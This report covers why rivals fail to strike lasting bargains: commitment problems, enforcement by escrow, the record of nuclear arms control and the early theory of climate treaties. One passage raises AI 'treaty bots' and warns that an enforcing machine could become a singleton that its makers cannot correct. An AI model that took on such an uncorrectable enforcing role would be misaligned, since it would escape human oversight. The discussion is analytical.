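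Without a world government, nobody prevents states from attacking each other, but that doesn't explain why they would choose a destructive war over a less destructive bargain. Fearon argues that rational leaders might fail to reach a bargain for two main reasons. Each side may know things that the other doesn't, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

If A and B are each certain of victory, each expects 0.9 from fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians badly underestimated the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win might have made the plan fail. Assadi suggests states might one day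 use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But he thinks technology could just as easily make deception more effective.

Powell doubts that hidden information can explain long wars. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and tactics well, yet many keep fighting. Hidden information is also an odd explanation for the outbreak of war in 1939. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but as it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

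Neither of Fearon's reasons lets us predict when a war will start. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that they are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals can have secrets, and incentives to lie about them, for decades without fighting. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### When power is about to shift

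A commitment problem can cause war even when the rivals have no secrets. Suppose two powers are competing for a prize worth 1 this decade and another worth 1 in the next. One power is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 now to 0.1 in the next decade. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war now takes both prizes. The declining power can therefore expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now, and the rising power 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

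| Outcome | Declining power | Rising power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| They divide each prize 70–30 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| The declining power takes the first prize and the rising power takes the second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both powers would prefer the 70–30 division to war. But by the next decade the declining power could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so the rising power could demand the whole second prize and get it. The most the rising power can credibly offer is therefore all of the first prize, worth 1.0. The declining power expects 1.3 from war, so it attacks.

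The rising power may sincerely intend to share the second prize, but that doesn't help unless it can bind itself, or its next government, to do so. Fearon argues that the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

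This result depends on the numbers, however. If the declining power's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could expect 0.4 from the second prize and 1.4 in total from peace, which is better than war. Peace would also be possible if war reduced each side's payoff by more than 0.4.

Powell generalises the example. Let *M*₁ be what the rising power can secure by force, *M*₂ what the declining power can secure, and *B* the total value available from now on. If the powers care as much about the future as the present, bargaining fails when

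*M*₁(next) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side is the growth in the rising power's strength, and the right side is what the two powers save by not fighting. In the example, the rising power can secure 0.5 by force now and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the next decade, an increase of 0.3, while peace saves only 0.2. The war doesn't depend on the rising power being greedy, because even if it later took only the 0.8 it could win by fighting, the declining power would get 1.2 in total, still less than 1.3.

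The same condition covers surprise attacks. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If A has an 80% chance of winning when it strikes first and only a 40% chance when B does, and war still costs each side 0.1, then A expects 0.7 from a surprise attack and B expects 0.5 from its own. These add up to 1.2, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. By negotiating, A gives B the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power toward B. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Europe's leaders exaggerated the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but they had been living in peace with the same weapons until then.

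Concessions can also shift power. Assadi observes that a country that receives 60% of disputed resources because it had a 60% chance of winning a war may use them to grow stronger and then demand more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which this does not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The stronger side makes one demand after another, each just small enough for the weaker side to accept. War becomes likely when one concession changes the balance abruptly, as handing over a mountain pass might. But a group that avoids war through repeated small concessions could still lose much of its influence over the future, even though each concession was better than fighting.

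A bargain might also fail because it is too expensive to defend. Powell notes that many models of war leave out the cost of weapons. If two powers must arm forever to deter each other, one of them may decide that fighting once would be cheaper. This is a particular worry for a settlement that must last thousands of years.

### What happened when a vote was binding

The commitment problem is severe because a single cheat can ruin a deal that most people would keep. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a group of five people to represent each generation. The first generation had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the group took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Later players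 could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish person would take 20.

When people chose individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 20 games, 18 continued to a second generation, and only four of those still had a full pool. That number fell to two in the third generation and zero in the fourth.

In another version, all five players voted on how much each should take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. When the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked, far fewer pools survived. Hauser and colleagues also ran simulations that randomly sampled the players' real decisions, and in these 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players.

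Voting helped partly because three people who wanted to save the pool could overrule two who didn't. It also seems to have reassured people, since 88% of players chose 10 or less when they voted. A rough calculation, assuming that everyone wants either 10 or 20 units and that groups form at random, shows why both effects mattered. If 68% of people want 10, all five members will want 10 in about 15% of groups, and at least three will in about 81%. Majority rule alone would therefore save most pools for one generation, but only about 4% for 15. If 88% want 10, nearly 99% of groups have a majority for restraint, and about 80% of pools last for 15 generations.

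The binding vote worked less well when preserving the pool required more restraint. Hauser and colleagues lowered the most a generation could safely take, first from 50 units to 40 and then to 30, and each step reduced a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points. Even so, more pools survived than when people chose individually.

The players were short-term workers hired through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to an article in Evonomics. Governments may behave differently when their security is at stake. More importantly, the experimenters imposed the result of the vote. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but states can refuse to join a treaty. A selfish majority could also have used the same vote to empty the pool. The experiment shows that binding rules can help a group that mostly wants restraint,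 but it does not show how rivals could create such rules.

### Binding without a world state

An agreement can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without being compelled, if the parties expect to deal with each other again. In the race payoff table near the start of this report, two powers got 3 each if both held back and 2 each if both raced, while one that raced against a restrained rival got 4. Suppose that each holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever. A power that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it can expect no net gain if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But the threat of retaliation can't protect Fearon's gunslingers, because the first betrayal kills the victim.

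People who share a resource can also police one another. Assadi cites an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into spots far enough apart that boats did not get in each other's way. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort because, as Ostrom explains, anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher entitled to it that day, who had a strong reason to defend it.

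Assadi says that the fishers' system needed no outside power, which is true of its daily operation. But Ostrom reports that the fishers left a copy of the agreed list with the mayor and the local gendarmes, and they lived under a state that punished murder and theft. A cheat could also gain only a morning's catch, which was not enough to take over the fishery. Great powers, by contrast, may be unable to see what their rivals are doing, and one successful breach could give the cheat a permanent advantage.

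States usually try to bind themselves with treaties, but "legally binding" can mean several things. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*, a 2015 collection of essays, separates a treaty's legal form from four other features: whether its provisions create obligations, whether they are precise enough to constrain anyone, whether a court can apply them, and whether anyone can enforce them. A government can ratify a treaty that has the right legal form but lacks the other four features.

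The Kyoto Protocol had penalties for countries that missed their targets, but Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) point out in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* that these penalties were not legally binding and that nobody would punish a country for ignoring them. They propose that each country instead deposit a large sum when it ratifies a climate treaty, and add to it every year until the period covered by its target begins. At the end of that period, countries that met their targets would get their money back, and the others would lose some or all of it. Because a third party would already hold the money, as in escrow, nobody would have to persuade a government to pay a fine.

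Assadi suggests that escrow could secure peace treaties too. In the example of the two powers, the rising power could give up the first prize and promise the declining power 0.4 of the second. The declining power would then get 1.4 and the rising power 0.6, which is more than either would get by fighting. The rising power would gain 0.4 by breaking its promise, but it would have no reason to do so if it would lose a deposit of 0.5.

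The deposit could also signal that a government means to cooperate. Bryan Druzin (2016), who proposes a similar international fund, puts more weight on this signal than on the penalty. A government that planned to cheat would expect to lose its money, so others can learn more about a government's intentions from its willingness to pay than from a speech.

Someone still has to hold the deposit, and the rising power must not be able to seize it or frighten the holder into returning it. The deposit must also be worth more than the gain from cheating. That might be feasible for a climate target, but losing a deposit would matter little to a power that could win control of the whole long-run future by cheating. Governments also have to accept the scheme before it can bind them. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* describes strong enforcement as a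 promising way out of a deadlock in which large emitters wait for one another to act, and discusses whether they would agree to it.

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could build machines to enforce their agreements. Assadi calls these "treaty bots". If the two sides designed such a machine together and neither could switch it off, each could rely on it to punish a breach even if the other side later regretted the deal. But each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden something in the design.

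The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard it could be to verify a disarmament agreement. Entrants in the contest write code that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly misbehaves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the 2015 contest and announced the result in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. In the contest's scenario, two states had agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors would measure each object, but to protect secret designs, the software would tell them only whether it matched a real warhead. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a short, readable program that could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones.

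The contest rewarded code that could pass an informal review by other programmers. Two governments that feared sabotage would probably check their software much more thoroughly. Assadi reports researcher Lennart Heim's comment that the trick might have failed in a programming language that let people prove mathematically what a program does. But a proof would not help if one side misunderstood what it had proved. NTI noted that inspectors could check hardware by choosing machines at random or taking them apart, while experts had no agreed method for developing trusted software.

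Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid the commitment problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because, if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains. Even if its code ran exactly as written, a machine built to enforce a treaty and strong enough to overrule every power that built it would be close to a singleton, and its makers might have no way to correct a mistake in its instructions.

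### Five questions about any commitment

A commitment can fail if it leaves some actors unbound. In the voting experiment, two unbound players out of five were enough to ruin most pools. A treaty may similarly bind governments but not the companies that do the work, or today's leaders but not their successors.

Whether a commitment holds depends partly on what the other parties can observe. Alanya's fishers could see a boat in the wrong place, but Åkesson's program would have passed inspection. The others also need to detect a breach in time, because a rival that discovers it only after the balance of power has shifted may no longer be able to respond.

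To deter cheating, the penalty for a breach has to exceed the gain, and somebody has to be willing to impose it. A threat of sanctions is weak if the sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them as much as the country that cheated.

If the rising power could withdraw from its agreement after the first decade, its promise to share the second prize would be worthless. But an agreement that nobody could leave might lock in a moral error, so rivals who expect to learn more may want a slow and visible way to withdraw.

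Perfect compliance is weak evidence that a commitment worked, unless we have some idea of what the parties would have done without it. In a review of how states comply with international law, David Victor (2000) warns of environmental commitments that look bold but affect countries' behaviour only where change already suits them. For example, a government that promises to close mines that are about to run out of coal will keep its word without changing anything.

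## What nuclear arms control shows about binding commitments

Nuclear arms control is the longest-running attempt by great powers to bind one another over something that could destroy them all. The first proposal, in 1946, was to put the whole nuclear industry under international ownership. Later agreements required much less, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals.

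### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a US committee under Dean Acheson published a *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. A board that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal had drafted it. The board thought inspection alone would fail, because a reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, and inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Anyone else who built such a plant would be in breach, whatever their purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a great lead by seizing the plants on its own soil.

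The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then negotiate controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

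Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had about nine. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check Soviet activities. This was a clear case of the commitment problem, since each government asked the other to weaken itself first and neither could prove that it would do its part later. Smaller steps would not have solved the problem, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was destroyed.

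On paper, the Baruch Plan bound every state and made breaches easy to recognise. But only a force able to defeat the Soviet Union could have threatened a penalty that would deter it, and in 1946 that meant the United States and its allies. Probably no plan would have satisfied Stalin anyway, since he had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

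### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves nuclear plants under national control. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which promise to pursue disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the treaty has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The four that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

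Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert nuclear material. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of weapon-ready plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, have gone missing. These checks help only where inspectors have access. In Iraq, they visited the sites the government had declared, but learned the extent of its hidden weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency later drew up a protocol that gives it wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

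A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with only three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after it used this clause, and sanctions have not made it disarm. But such failures may make penalties look less effective than they are. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions works best on governments that depend on the United States, because it deters them from ever starting a programme. A count of the sanctions that Washington imposed leaves out those successes.

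We can't tell from the forecasts how much of the restraint came from the treaty, because a country with no interest in nuclear weapons can join and comply without changing its behavior. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this objection to treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996).

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating countries' underlying willingness to make such commitments and accounting for it when comparing members with non-members. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the raw record, but it can't fully rule out the objection. A government might give up its nuclear plans for a private reason, such as a new promise of American protection, and sign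 the treaty the following year. Researchers could not tell from its general attitude to treaties that the decision came first.

Joining could also matter to a government that already leans towards restraint. Argentina and Brazil had each run nuclear programmes that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries, and both later joined the NPT. Each may have preferred to go without a bomb as long as its neighbour did too. Inspection let them act on that preference, so the agreements could have made a difference even though both governments wanted the result.

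### Bans on testing

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground and continued them for decades. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

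A treaty against all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has never come into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries are parties. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, states have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 in the five decades before, a fall of about 99% in the annual rate.

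Part of the explanation may be that the countries with the most testing experience have little to gain from new tests. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The moratorium is therefore close to self-enforcing for the United States. This explains less well why China, which would have more to learn, has also refrained from open testing since 1996.

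The moratorium is now under strain. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by officials did not settle whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The United States also accuses China of a secret test in 2020, while China says it honours the moratorium. The dispute is hard to resolve from outside because a small explosion in a large cavity sends out much weaker shock waves. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives and was meant to make such tests easier to detect.

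### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their own arsenals in 1972, when both had far more weapons than they needed to destroy each other.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | It expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it for several more years |
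| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States gave six months' notice and left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads assigned to them | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections | It expired in 2009, and New START followed |
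| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

The SALT I negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could photograph a missile silo but not count the warheads inside the missile. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, and their long-range arsenals kept growing. SALT II would have restricted this, but it never came into force because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before the US Senate had voted on it. Both sides broadly observed it anyway until President Reagan dropped its limits in 1986.

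Inspection made more ambitious limits possible. Under the INF Treaty, officials from the two sides watched each other destroy a total of 2,692 missiles and stationed observers outside a missile factory in each country. Under New START, inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to protect their design. But the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that these visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023, he said that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the West sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's limits.

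The parties sometimes cheated, but slowly and on a small scale. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and Moscow admitted the breach six years later. Russia's alleged violation of the INF Treaty involved a missile that the United States had years to investigate. Neither the radar nor the missile enabled Moscow to disarm the United States. A country that hid 100 warheads beyond New START's limit of 1,550 would have had about 6% more than allowed and would still have faced devastating retaliation. A late or weak penalty may be enough when a cheater gains so little.

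Much of the decline in nuclear weapons since the 1980s followed from an easing of the rivalry itself, though treaties probably made it more predictable. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running estimate for the Federation of American Scientists, put the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at 12,187, a drop of 83%. They note that officials often attribute this to current or recent agreements, although the great majority of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Some of the largest cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no formal inspection.

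### Since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump called the treaty a bad deal and said he wanted a better one. The two sides reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). When those six months were up, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ cited a source who said that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

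Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says those words helped lead to the INF Treaty and START I. But in 1985 the American and Soviet governments were already negotiating over particular missiles.

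The United States objects to another treaty with Russia alone mainly because of China. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. They estimate that it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though most of its warheads are in storage. The US Department of Defense expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding roughly 95 a year. Russia has about 4,400 warheads available for military use and the United States about 3,700. China gives the gap between its arsenal and theirs as its reason for refusing three-way reductions.

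There is little sign yet of an arms race between the United States and Russia. SIPRI's count of deployed warheads worldwide rose by about 100 to 4,012, but mainly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. They also warn that the end of New START has removed the official data that such estimates partly relied on. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell if either country starts loading more warheads onto its missiles.

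In May 2026, NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its inspected nuclear sites. Another government might conclude from the attacks that inspection offers little protection, or that a secret programme is too dangerous to start.

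*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove proposals that would have committed them to specific steps on disarmament. The last draft no longer called for a successor to New START. The UN's disarmament chief pointed out that members are still legally bound by the NPT despite the failed conference. No state has followed North Korea in leaving the treaty.

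### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with a larger number of short-range ones. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for compensation and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

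The Budapest Memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. Better monitoring would not have helped, because the whole world could see Russia's breach. Ukraine had asked for security guarantees, but American negotiators would offer only "assurances", since a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight. In 2014 the Russian foreign minister would not attend the consultations, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. Western countries imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do so, and Putin evidently thought the breach was worth the consequences or expected milder ones.

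The timing made things worse, because Ukraine gave up its warheads within two years, while Russia had to refrain from attacking for as long as Ukraine existed. Russia had put up nothing that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. It did respect the border for almost twenty years, but that is little evidence that the promise restrained it, since Russia was weak in the 1990s and dealt with friendlier governments in Kyiv for some of those years.

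Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to take over the weapons and maintain them. It might also have faced sanctions, or a Russian attack before it was ready. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should take the risk, because Russia would one day threaten it and nobody else would defend it. He was right about the Russian threat, but Ukraine might still have failed to build a working deterrent in time.

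### Visibility and the balance of power

One optimistic reading of this record is that a few rivals can make limited bargains last when each can see what the others are doing. Washington and Moscow limited some of their weapons for half a century, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear rivalry. By contrast, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

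On a more sceptical reading, great powers accept only limits that preserve their relative power. The Baruch Plan would have changed the balance, and it failed. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but the United States had more warheads at the time. New START set equal ceilings. The NPT was unequal, but it favoured the states with the most power to enforce it, and many of the others could give up the bomb knowing that their neighbours were doing the same.

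The INF Treaty is the hardest case for sceptics who think governments only accept arms treaties that preserve the balance, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. Sceptics can plausibly answer that Gorbachev may have gained security from the exchange, since the American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes and the Soviet ones could not reach America. But their theory predicts little if any concession can count as preserving the balance once we know that a government accepted it.

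A lack of visibility is a weaker explanation for the end of New START. The treaty still had only two parties, and inspections could have resumed if both governments had allowed them. Russia kept inspectors out because of a war in a third country, and the United States let the treaty lapse largely because another power's arsenal was growing. By contrast, the ban on biological weapons treated both sides equally but still failed to stop the Soviet programme when neither side could inspect the other. It seems that rivals need both to see each other's conduct and to find the balance between them tolerable, and that improving one will not make up for losing the other.

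Adding China makes both conditions harder to meet. The number of relationships to monitor rises from one to three, and it would rise to ten if Britain and France also joined. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia demands their inclusion. Equality also becomes harder to define. Some American strategists want forces large enough to deal with Russia and China together. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as both combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, no agreement could satisfy them unless China had none.

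A bargain over the long-run future would probably have to survive many such changes in power. The gains from cheating would also be much larger than under New START, which restricted weapons that neither country could have used to win. The nuclear record therefore supports hopes for temporary limits between rivals more than hopes for a permanent settlement.

### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also did not use them in wars against countries that had none. In her account, people came to regard nuclear weapons as abhorrent and unlike any others, and leaders either shared that view or knew the consequences of defying it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained that this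 attitude stood in the way of using nuclear weapons and wanted to break it down. His complaint suggests that the norm was probably having some effect, since it frustrated a powerful official who rejected it.

The taboo against using nuclear weapons is encouraging for those who hope that values can restrain powerful actors. It grew without a treaty that bound the nuclear powers, and it protected countries that had nothing to offer in exchange. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

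They also had practical reasons to hold back. In 1967, scientists advising the US government concluded that nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam and might lead the other side to use them against American bases. Survey experiments suggest that the public has a weaker moral aversion to using nuclear weapons than Tannenwald's account might lead us to expect. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike, even when told it would kill two million civilians. The respondents did not have to decide whether to use real weapons, but a leader who wanted to break the taboo might not meet the public resistance that Tannenwald's theory relies on.

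The taboo also applies only to using nuclear weapons. It did not stop governments from building 70,000 warheads, and no nuclear power has yet had to choose between keeping to it and being conquered. Leaders give up little by endorsing it, and they can still threaten their neighbours. In January 2022 all five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and within days Putin had put his nuclear forces on a higher level of alert.

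## What climate agreements show about binding commitments

Governments negotiating over the climate have less to fear from any single rival than nuclear powers do, but there are many more of them, nearly 200. They too face a collective action problem, because a country that refuses to cut its emissions still benefits when others cut theirs.

### Why a valuable treaty may attract few members

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no one can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. In a simple version of the paper's model with ten identical countries, each country that cuts emissions pays 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, so none does, even though each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 if all ten cut.

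Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. They will cut emissions only if each cut is worth more to the members together than the 2.5 it costs, which takes at least three members.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they don't cut) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 52.5 |
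| 10 | 7.5 | none outside | 75 |

Only the treaty with three members is stable. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth country would get 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. In any larger treaty, the others would keep cutting after a member left, so leaving would save that member a cost of 2.5 and lose it a benefit of only 1. Members would therefore leave until three remained, and the world's net benefit would be 22.5 out of a possible 75.

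In Barrett's model, treaties tend to attract most countries when cuts are expensive and countries therefore have little to gain from cooperating. If each cut cost 6.5, it would take seven members to make cutting worthwhile, and a treaty of seven would be stable. It would achieve 70% of the possible gain, but that gain would now be only 35.

Repeated dealings do less to sustain cooperation than we might expect, because punishing a cheat can hurt everyone else. Suppose a country that cheats must make amends by cutting emissions alone for one round while the others stop. In a treaty of three, the other two each get a payoff of 1 in that round instead of their usual 0.5, so they are glad to punish. In a treaty of ten, the others each get 1 instead of 7.5, so they would rather forgive the cheat. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires that countries never gain by calling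 off a punishment, and proves that only a "small" number can then sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, the largest such number can be below three, or it can be 200 or more.

Real treaties often have many more than three members. The economist Bård Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives an average of 25 for environmental agreements, and some have well over a hundred. Many of these agreements may require little that their members would not have done anyway. But *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), by Marco Battaglini and Harstad, describes a way for a demanding treaty to gain members too. A country that has invested heavily in green technology can expect the others to ask it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation, so a short treaty discourages investment. If a country refuses to join, the members can respond by signing a short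 treaty and waiting for it to join later, which leaves the reluctant country worse off too. The threat is credible because the members would rather wait than commit themselves for decades without that country.

### Kyoto and Paris

By Harstad's count, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012. Their targets were legally binding. China and India had no targets, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Hovi and colleagues observed that nobody would punish a country for ignoring this penalty, and that a country could also escape it by refusing a new target.

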